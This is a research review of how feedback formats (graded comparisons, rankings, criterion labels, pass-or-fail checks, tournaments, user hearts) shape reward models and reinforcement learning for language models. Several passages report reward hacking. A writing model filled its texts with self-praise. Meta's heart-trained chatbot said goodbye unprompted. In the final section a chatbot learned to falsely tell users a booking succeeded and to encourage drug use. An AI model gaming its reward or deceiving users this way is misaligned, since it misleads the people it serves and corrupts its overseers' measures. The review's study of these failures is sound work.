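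Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar grades for each pair. They dropped a tenth of the pairs because even those three grades were far apart, and 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 pairs. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.878 after filtering. Much of this rise was inevitable because the filter removed outlying grades and then the pairs on which people still disagreed, so 0.489 is the better guide to how consistently people grade a preference.

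Ratings and comparisons matched much more closely here than in *Peering Through Preferences*, where different people gave the ratings and the comparisons. The correlation between the grade and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, probably because the same person made both judgements with both answers in view. Even so, the five-level scale was too coarse to separate many answers that people could tell apart. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

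### Three losses for graded comparisons

Wang and colleagues then trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on each kind of label. The rating model learned to predict an answer's helpfulness rating, with squared error as its loss. For the comparisons they tried three losses. Write $\Delta$ for the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and $m$ for the grade, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

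$$L_{\text{plain}} = \log(1+e^{-\Delta}) \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = \log(1+e^{\,m-\Delta}) \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = m\,\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$$

The plain loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the grade. The margin loss, from *Llama 2*, pushes for a wider gap between the two scores when the grade is stronger. The team's own scaled loss treats a pair with a grade of 3 as if it appeared three times in the data, but doesn't require a gap of any particular size. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the scores apart.

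| Grade | Current gap $\Delta$ | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Much better | 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Much better | 5 | 0.007 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The trained reward models had to pick the better answer in each of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. The overall score is the average of four category scores, three of which appear below.

| Training | Overall | Good against great chat answers | Safety | Mathematics and code |
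|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, plain loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, extrapolated | 94.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

With about 3,000 test pairs, a score near 93% has a sampling error of roughly half a point, so ratings and scaled comparisons are tied. The 1.5-point gap between ratings and plain comparisons is more likely to be real, but the order of the formats varies by category. Plain comparisons scored highest of any single format on mathematics and code and lowest on safety.

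Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the label. Their margin model doesn't fit this conclusion well. It used the grades but scored no higher overall than the plain model, so how the loss uses the grades evidently matters too.

Training on ratings first and scaled comparisons second raised the rating model's score by 0.7 points. This could be because ratings supply the rough level of an answer and comparisons separate answers with equal ratings, but the gain is small, and the plain and margin losses produced no gain in the second stage. The researchers then raised the score to 94.1 without new labels by moving the model's weights further in the same direction as the second stage had, choosing the distance from about 30 candidates.

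Training on the annotators' written reasons for their choices, a still richer form of feedback, did not help. A model trained to write out such reasons before naming the winner scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a similar model trained only to name the winner.

The formats differ more in what a developer can do with the scores. The rating model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The best comparison-trained model scored the RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7, and these scores are meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

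Wang and colleagues also put the three losses into DPO and trained the language model directly. The three models scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. On Arena Hard, all three scored about 53, slightly below the model's score of 55.7 before training. Reinforcement learning with the 94.1 preference model did better, but the choice of algorithm made a far larger difference than the use of grades. With the same preference model and prompts, PPO reached 58.6 and REINFORCE reached 85.0.

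### Learning the boundaries between grades

Both the margin and the scaled loss treat "much better" as three times "slightly better", a ratio that somebody simply picked. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the model learn the spacing instead. (The "binary" preferences of the title are plain pairwise comparisons.) They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Boundaries divide the possible score gaps into seven zones, one for each grade and one for a tie. If a grade's zone runs from $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ to $\zeta_{\text{high}}$, its probability is

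$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - \Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - \Delta)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic curve and $\Delta$ is now the first answer's score minus the second's. Suppose the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. Answers A and B about the blue sky have a gap of 1, so the model expects "A much better" 12% of the time, "A better" 26%, "A slightly better" 24%, a tie 20%, and some preference for B 18%. If an annotator says "much better", training can widen the gap between the scores or lower the boundary for that grade. With a single boundary at zero, the method becomes Bradley-Terry.

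The method needs a penalty on large boundaries. Otherwise, once every example falls in the right zone, the model can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all the scores and boundaries by the same factor. The method also assumes that wider gaps make stronger grades more likely, which contradicts the theorem in favor of discarding grades.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of two Nvidia datasets, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder benchmark that varies the style of the answers. The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and dataset. "Soft labels" turn each grade into a fixed probability, such as 0.95 for the strongest.

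| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned boundaries, the same in both directions | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Learned boundaries, separate for each direction | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Scaled loss | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Margin loss | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 |

The symmetric version had the best averages, but it beat all three older methods in only 7 of the 12 tests. The version with separate boundaries was no better than the older methods, so learning the spacing isn't enough by itself to improve on them.

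Every method in the table uses the grades. To measure what the grades add, the researchers also trained one Llama model with the plain loss. It made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for the symmetric version. The gain is large but comes from a single model and dataset. The count is also hard to reconcile with the main results, because 282 errors would be an error rate of 9%, but the same method's average score on the benchmark was 84.3%. Different category sizes could explain part of the difference.

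Afsharrad and colleagues give more weight to the size of the errors. When the plain model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer 3.8 points higher on average, compared with 0.5 for the symmetric version. But each model has its own scale, and the penalty on boundaries keeps the symmetric version's scores small whether they are right or wrong. A fair comparison would divide each error by the model's typical gap between scores.

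The researchers also tested how well the model predicts the grade itself. On 448 new pairs, its prediction was within one level of the correct grade 72.5% of the time. The older methods reached at most 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted grade boundaries to their final scores. Those methods are weak baselines, however, because always answering "tie" would come within one level about 55% of the time, given the distribution of grades in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

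In a more informative test of how much the grades matter, the researchers randomly moved every grade in the training data up or down one level. The model's RewardBench average hardly changed, at 84.6 compared with 84.3 without the shift. Such a shift can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. When the researchers replaced half of the grades with random ones, the average fell to 75.7. The model's score depended on the direction of each preference, and perhaps its rough strength, but not on the exact grade.

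### From pairs to full rankings

A full ranking covers more answers but gives no more detail about each pair. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over all the pairs from each ranking to avoid overfitting. A ranking of nine answers therefore counted as much in training as a ranking of four, and each of its 36 pairs had a sixth of the weight of a pair from the shorter ranking.

The resulting preference models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors who supplied their training data and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would. The project shows that rankings work, but because OpenAI did not collect separate pairs for comparison, it does not show whether they work better than pairs.

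Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, compared ranked and binary feedback using a method they call ranked choice preference optimisation. A preference model, not people, ranked several model-written answers to each prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on either a pair, the best of five answers, or the best two of five in order. As in DPO, the language model learns from these choices directly.

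They tried two models of how an annotator chooses. The Plackett-Luce model gives DPO when there are only two answers. In the other, a version of the Mallows model, only an answer's place in the true order matters, and each step down multiplies the chance of being chosen by a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. If $\phi$ is 0.5, the four blue sky answers have chances of 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. Plackett-Luce uses the qualities themselves and gives 59%, 22%, 18% and 1%, so the wrong answer D is almost never chosen.

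The Mallows loss also differs from DPO's in shape. Tang and Feng smooth it so that close pairs affect training most and badly misordered pairs hardly affect it, much as in KTO. The table gives win rates against answers from GPT-4 models.

| Assumption | Feedback | AlpacaEval 2 | The same, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | Pair (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
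| Plackett-Luce | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett-Luce | Best two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows | Pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows | Best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

The best method beat DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, but two thirds of that gain came from changing the loss while still training on pairs. Moving from pairs to the best two of five added another 4 points. After correcting for length, the advantage over DPO was less than a point, so longer answers probably account for much of the original gain. On Arena Hard, changing the loss added 4 points and the richer feedback added less than 1. Length-corrected results on other models were mixed. The best method beat DPO by 6 points on Mistral 7B and lost to it by 2 on Gemma 2 9B.

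Longer rankings gave no further improvement. With the Mallows loss, the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 52.6% for ranking the best three answers and 51.1% for ranking all five, about the same as for naming only the best. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to order and so add noise. Their preference model could rank five answers as easily as it picked one, but human annotators would have to work harder to rank more answers, which further weakens the case for collecting long rankings from people.

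How a developer uses a ranking can matter more than having it, and neither splitting it into pairs nor using it whole is reliably better. When Tang and Feng split the best-two-of-five rankings into all the pairs they imply, seven for each prompt, and trained DPO on those, the length-corrected score fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. Overlap between the pairs may be the cause, as it was for OpenAI. But *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which split pairs gave better results in practice than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings.

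In the same experiments, KTO reached 29.7% on AlpacaEval 2, or 32.6% with the length correction, well below DPO. This fits the guidance in the KTO paper that DPO should do better on comparisons with few contradictions. Here a single preference model ordered all the answers, so the comparisons could not contradict each other.

### Yes-or-no questions about one criterion

Several narrow yes-or-no labels can record differences that a single thumbs up or down on the whole answer misses. In the blue sky example, A, B and C all get a thumbs up, although B rambles and C is curt. Asking "Is it concise?" separates B from C, and asking "Does it give enough detail?" separates C from A.

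*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later Nvidia paper, argues that narrow questions are also easier to learn from. People approve of answers for different reasons. On some Reddit forums the top comment is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it is usually the most correct. A model trained on plain approval has to infer which qualities earned it, whereas a label such as "accuracy of information: yes" specifies the quality. People may also have different standards for a "good" answer but agree more readily on whether an answer repeats itself.

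The researchers took the labels from short reviews that people had written on 40,821 pairs of answers, rather than asking annotators such questions directly. The language model DeepSeek V3 listed the criteria in each review, quoted the supporting words, and marked each criterion as met, partly met or not met. The researchers dropped the 13.8% that were partly met. They also kept a criterion only if all the annotators who reviewed the answer had raised something similar, which cut 1.2 million labels to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging duplicates. In a check of 126 labels, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted label 88.9% of the time.

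The preference model takes a prompt, one answer and one criterion, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$. Wang and colleagues compared it with a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers. Both were trained from the same 70-billion-parameter model. JudgeBench, in the last column, tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer to a difficult question.

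| Training labels | Criterion at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One yes-or-no label for helpfulness | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Labels for many criteria | Accuracy of information | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Labels for many criteria | Chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The helpfulness row is the most relevant to accept-or-reject labels. An answer was labeled "yes" if all three annotators had called it mostly or perfectly helpful, and "no" if all three had called it slightly helpful or not helpful. These labels are close to a thumbs up or down on the whole answer, and the model trained on them was at least as accurate as the one trained on comparisons. Its lead is small, and JudgeBench has only a few hundred questions, so a score there is uncertain by about 2 points. Requiring three people to agree also produces much cleaner labels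 than a single user's rating. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that comparisons are always the better format.

The advantage of many criteria depends partly on choosing the right one for each test. When the researchers used accuracy for everything, the JudgeBench score fell to 70.9, slightly below the simple helpfulness label's score. They also made some odd choices, such as using "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. That criterion has little to do with reasoning, which suggests that they may have picked criteria based on the results. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, the lead over comparisons shrank to about 1 point on both benchmarks.

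Narrow questions seem to help most when style is misleading. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the many-criteria model scored 80.5 and the comparison model 64.2. On the easy pairs, where style favors the better answer, the comparison model led 89.2 to 85.5. The comparison model had apparently learned to reward style, which helped it on the easy pairs and hurt it on the hard ones.

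Knowing the criterion made less difference when annotators had judged the answers against it directly. Wang and colleagues built a test of 487 pairs in which three people agreed that one answer met a criterion, such as avoiding repetition, and the other did not. The many-criteria model picked the right answer in 91.6% of pairs. The comparison model did almost as well, at 89.5%, without seeing the criterion, presumably because an answer that meets one criterion is usually better overall.

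The team also used the labels for reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B. Its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the criteria-based reward, and to 47.5 with the comparison model's reward. However, the labels were not the only difference, because the criteria-based reward came from a model that reasons step by step before each verdict and takes over 100 times as long.

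With narrow yes-or-no labels, the developer has to decide how much each quality matters. If one answer is accurate but long-winded and another is concise but incomplete, the labels record those qualities but not which answer is better. An annotator who compares the two answers has to weigh the qualities against each other, and so does a user who gives one of them a thumbs up.

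## Tasks with a checkable answer

In the 2021 code experiment, a model trained to tell working functions from broken ones was only slightly better at picking good samples than a model trained by imitation. Developers have since used the same kind of label to build strong reasoning models, and Zhao and colleagues credit such training with the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use. These results are compatible because the 2021 experiment used test results to train a model to judge finished answers, while the later methods use them to train the model that writes the answers.

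### A verifier for school mathematics

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI, reported a contrary result. It introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The researchers trained GPT-3 models to imitate human-written solutions to 7,500 of the problems. Each model then wrote 100 solutions to every training problem, and the researchers labeled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. A second model, the verifier, learned from these labels to estimate the chance that a solution was correct. For each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one.

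A 6-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation solved about 21% of the problems. With a verifier, a model of this size slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter one trained only by imitation, so the verifier improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in size. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems. It also became less reliable when choosing from more than 400 solutions, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong solution that it scored too highly. Some of Anthropic's code preference models had the same weakness.

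Askell and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the mathematics experiment used thousands of times less data and because their own imitators were probably much stronger, having already been trained on a great deal of Python. The second reason is more convincing. The gap in data is much smaller when counted in labeled solutions, with up to 750,000 for mathematics and about 4 million from each code model. Cobbe and colleagues also found that extra data helped verifiers more than imitators, so a larger dataset should have favored Anthropic's preference models. The mathematics imitators were clearly weak. Cobbe and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that an imitator would need $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems.

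The two teams also compared the methods differently. Cobbe and colleagues gave the imitator one attempt at each problem, while the verifier could choose from 100. Askell and colleagues had both methods rank the same 100 samples, and the imitator ranked them by the probabilities it assigned to them. Some of the verifier's advantage in Cobbe and colleagues' results may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

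Task difficulty may matter too. Researchers later revisited the question with 1,890 LeetCode programming problems. They concluded that imitation can teach a model to tell a good solution from a bad one for one such pair per problem, but not for several. They thought their result differed from Anthropic's because their problems were harder.

### Training on the model's own attempts

A judge of finished answers can only choose from those the other model has written. If 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, 100 attempts include a correct one 63% of the time. In the other 37% of cases, even a perfect judge has no correct answer to choose. A user who asks the model for a single answer still gets a correct one only 1% of the time.

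Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises that 1%. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The improved model then writes new attempts, so it keeps learning from its current mistakes instead of a fixed set of old ones. Because the reward comes from the check and not from a model's estimate of the result, a wrong answer that looks right gets no reward unless the tests miss it.

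In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it without any example solutions. The model, called R1-Zero, wrote 16 attempts at each question. Simple rules rewarded correct attempts by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code on test cases, and a second reward encouraged the required format. The researchers did not use a learned reward model for reasoning because they had found that large-scale training against such a model leads to reward hacking, in which the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

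In 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%, well above the average for human competitors.

R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. The reward depended on the final answer, so a detour did not lower it if the model then got the problem right. This fits Zhao and colleagues' argument that comparisons can discourage useful backtracking, although DeepSeek did not train the same model on comparisons to see whether it would backtrack less.

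Pass-or-fail training can also improve a model that has already learned by imitation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) started with a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Training with GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, raised its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 33.5 to 40.0, and a new algorithm called ConSPO raised it to 44.4. On the 2026 AIME, which took place after the original model's release, the original, GRPO and ConSPO models scored 13.9, 20.4 and 23.9 respectively. The experiment didn't include a model that continued to learn by imitation, so it doesn't show how much of the gain further imitation could have produced.

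### How pass or fail becomes a comparison

GRPO doesn't use a pass as an absolute score. It compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass scores $0.75/0.43 = +1.73$ and each failure scores $-0.25/0.43 = -0.58$. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, in proportion to the score.

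| Passes out of 8 | Score of a pass | Score of a failure | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

A label's effect depends on the other attempts at the same problem. A lone success on a hard problem counts seven times as much as one of seven successes on an easy problem.

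The last column comes from an equivalent way to write the objective. If a share $p$ of the attempts pass, GRPO maximises

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\left(\bar{s}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fail}}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ measures how much more likely the model now makes those attempts than when it wrote them, averaged over tokens and with limits on large changes. (This leaves out the penalty for drift.) Training thus widens the gap between passes and failures, much as DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) writes the same objective as a sum over every pair of one pass and one failure. With two passes and six failures, there are 12 such pairs.

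*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards and no limit on the size of updates, DPO and a variant of GRPO both build their updates from differences between a good attempt and a bad one, and differ only in how much weight they give each pair. The model therefore learns from comparisons, even though the check labels each answer separately as accepted or rejected.

Comparing attempts at the same problem also avoids the failure that Jung and colleagues found when accepted and rejected answers came from different prompts. In GRPO, the scores for each problem add up to zero, so the attempts at a difficult problem can't all receive negative scores.

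GRPO still treats all passes in a group alike, and all failures. ConSPO uses the same labels but gives more weight to failures that the model considers likely and to passes that it barely favors over the failures. For each pass, its loss is

$$-\tau \log \frac{e^{s_{\text{pass}}/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{pass}}/\tau} + \sum_{\text{failures}} e^{s_{\text{fail}}/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is now the average log probability per token and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the likeliest failures. The fraction has the same form as the Plackett-Luce chance of choosing the pass as the best of the set. ConSPO also requires a gap between passes and failures that grows during training. These changes account for its lead of 4.4 points over GRPO in the mathematics experiment. Six other GRPO variants scored between 39.0 and 42.8, so here, as with DPO and KTO, the loss mattered even though the labels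 stayed the same.

### When every attempt gets the same label

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This is common with very hard or very easy problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time passes all eight in 66%. Adding attempts helps only slowly on hard problems: doubling them to 16 reduces the 92% to 85%.

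DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, generates extra groups of attempts and drops those in which every attempt got the same result. This keeps each update full of useful examples, but the model still has to generate the discarded attempts, and it never learns from problems that are far too hard for it.

Partial credit is another remedy. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose tools can prove that code meets its specification. A program that builds but fails verification earns part of the reward, so eight unsuccessful attempts can still earn different rewards and give the model something to learn from. The average reward rose quickly in training, but results on held-out problems did not keep pace, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting. Because partial credit rewards programs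 that fail verification, the average could also have risen because more programs built, even if no more of them passed verification.

### Rewards for writing

R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read and mixed languages, and it was weaker at writing and open-ended questions, which its automatic checks did not cover. DeepSeek therefore added other kinds of feedback when it built R1. For helpfulness, it trained a preference model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its models. For safety, it trained a model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe. It kept automatic checks for mathematics and code. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

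Parts of a writing task can be checkable. *RLMR* (2025) combines a preference model trained on 200,000 human comparisons with a check that a text passes only if it meets every constraint in the prompt. Narrow yes-or-no questions like those in *RLBFF* extend this approach to qualities such as clarity, but none of these checks can be used to decide which of two good stories is better.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turns comparisons into pass-or-fail scores. The language model writes a group of texts for each prompt, and the training program picks one at random as a reference. An AI judge compares every text with the reference. A text that beats it gets +1 and any other gets −1, so the standard rises as the model improves. If the reference is unusually good or bad, almost every text gets the same label. The program therefore drops a group of 16 if 13 or more texts have the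 same label, much as DAPO drops groups that all pass or all fail.

The researchers compared this method with GRPO, using an ordinary preference model that scores one text at a time. Both runs started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The in-house score comes from a separate preference model that the team trained to match human judgements.

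| Training | In-house score | WritingBench score | Average length of text | Self-praise and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 6.89 | – | – |
| Single scores | 2.83 | 8.87 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Comparison with a random text | 3.84 | 8.29 | 1,292 | 58 |

The model trained on single scores did best on the public benchmark WritingBench, but Jia and colleagues discount this result because they had seen its texts turn into gibberish during training. The model had also learned to add long passages explaining how well it had met the request.

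The judge that made the comparisons agreed with people less often than the preference model did, at 57.5% versus 64.7% on one set of writing preferences and 54.8% versus 62.8% on another. Training with the judge still produced a better writer, perhaps because the judge's errors were harder to exploit. For example, empty self-praise gains a text little when the reference it is compared with has it too. But the training algorithm also changed, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

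The preference model was trained on 200,000 comparisons, so the experiment compares two ways of using such a model and gives little evidence about what to ask annotators. Human judgments also give weaker evidence of a difference than the automatic scores do. In a second experiment, which began with a model that already wrote well, people judged texts for 166 prompts. They preferred the model trained on comparisons 28 times and the one trained on single scores 18 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and called the rest ties.

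### Tournaments for open-ended tasks

Travel planning and research reports are even harder to score, because an AI agent takes many steps and there are many acceptable results. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an AI judge's scores for such work get closer together as the agent improves. The random variation in the judge's scores from one scoring to the next was about as large as the differences between attempts.

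GRPO makes this worse because dividing by the spread of the scores enlarges small differences. If four travel plans score 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 and the differences are only noise, they still affect the model as much as the difference between a terrible plan and a perfect one would.

ArenaRL ranks the attempts in a tournament instead. The agent writes one plan by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares every other plan with it to get a rough order. The plans then enter a knockout, where the top plan in that order faces the bottom one in the first round. Plans that survive longer rank higher, and ties between plans eliminated in the same round are broken by their average match scores. The judge sees each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. ArenaRL then replaces the ranks with evenly spaced rewards, as GOPO does, and applies the GRPO formula.

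The researchers tested several tournament formats with groups of eight. The win rate is the share of travel tasks, excluding ties, on which two AI judges preferred the agent's work to a fixed set of plans from stronger models.

| Ranking method | Comparisons per group | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each plan against one reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
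| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every plan against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons. Group size made more difference than the choice between these methods. The win rate rose from 20.8% with two plans per group, which is a single pairwise comparison, to 41.8% with 16. A larger group gives a longer ranking, but it is also more likely to include an excellent plan, so the gain doesn't come from ranking alone.

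ArenaRL's best results were 41.8% on travel, with groups of 16, and 64.3% on research reports, with groups of eight. GRPO with single scores reached 16.4% and 25.2%. This comparison is unfair to GRPO because its judge saw only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also saw the reasoning and tool use. One of the two AI judges in the final test had also supplied the rewards during training. On ordinary writing tasks, the judges scored each text alone, so the test did not favor a model trained on comparisons. ArenaRL still averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO.

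*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, allows a fairer comparison of three kinds of reward because it uses the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same judge for each. All three agents first imitated example solutions, and the judge saw only final answers. The research win rates count only the tasks on which an agent produced a valid report.

| Reward | Travel win rate | Research win rate | Valid reports |
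|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| Score for each answer | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| +1 or −1 against a random answer | 25.8% | 40.1% | 88% |
| Share of wins against all other answers | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |

Single scores brought no improvement on travel, one comparison per answer helped considerably, and a ranking based on all pairwise comparisons helped more. This is some of the clearest evidence that richer relative feedback improves training on open-ended tasks. With eight groups of 16 answers, the full ranking required 960 comparisons per training step, compared with 128 single scores. Averaging seven or eight scores per answer would have used about as many judge calls and reduced the noise, but the paper doesn't include that test.

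ArenaFlow reached a 55.4% win rate on travel with 248 judge calls. It uses the ArenaRL tournament, but its judge also identifies the steps that decided each match and describes useful strategies, which the agent stores and later reads as part of its instructions. The win rate fell to 41.2% without the stored strategies and to 48.6% without extra credit for the decisive steps. ArenaRL scored 35.9% in the same paper without first imitating examples, so much of ArenaFlow's gain over it came from the judge's explanations of why a plan won.

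## Thumbs, clicks and votes in deployed products

A popular product gets more judgements from its users for free than any developer could pay annotators to produce. Users normally see one answer at a time, so most of this feedback consists of accept-or-reject labels, such as a thumbs up, a heart or an accepted code suggestion. Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each described training on such labels, and all three saw users' approval rise. Meta and OpenAI also found that their models had learned to please people in unwanted ways.

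### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta has published the most detailed numbers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They chose this signal partly because of how well it predicted whether new users stayed. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is a correlation, and cheerful people may both give more hearts and stay longer.

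Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. A label this rare carries at most 0.011 bit per message, so the labels on a million messages carry no more information than about 11,000 error-free comparisons. Meta made up for this by drawing on many more messages. Its training set had a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, and collecting that many hearts at a 0.1% rate would take about 100 million messages. Messages without a heart all counted as negative examples, although most of their readers may have been satisfied.

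Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards: predicted hearts, safety, and a helpfulness score learned from expert annotators' comparisons. They made three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Messages with "bye" |
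|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley-Terry score mean little because the score has no natural zero. If the helpfulness model is well calibrated, the gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the version trained without hearts about 56% of the time.

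People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving, sometimes turn after turn. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

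It did predict hearts very well, however. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in how often users gave hearts. The problem was with hearts as a measure. They are more common in topics such as companionship, which creates the mismatch between prompts that Jung and colleagues correct for. Meta's training picked the best of four answers to the same prompt, so higher scores for a topic cancelled out, but higher scores for goodbyes did not.

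### Simulated users who reward bad advice

About six months before Meta's paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that the results could be much worse. They used language models to simulate users and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the simulated users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. The next round began with the updated model.

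In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that. The original model almost never did these things in either setting, but the behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

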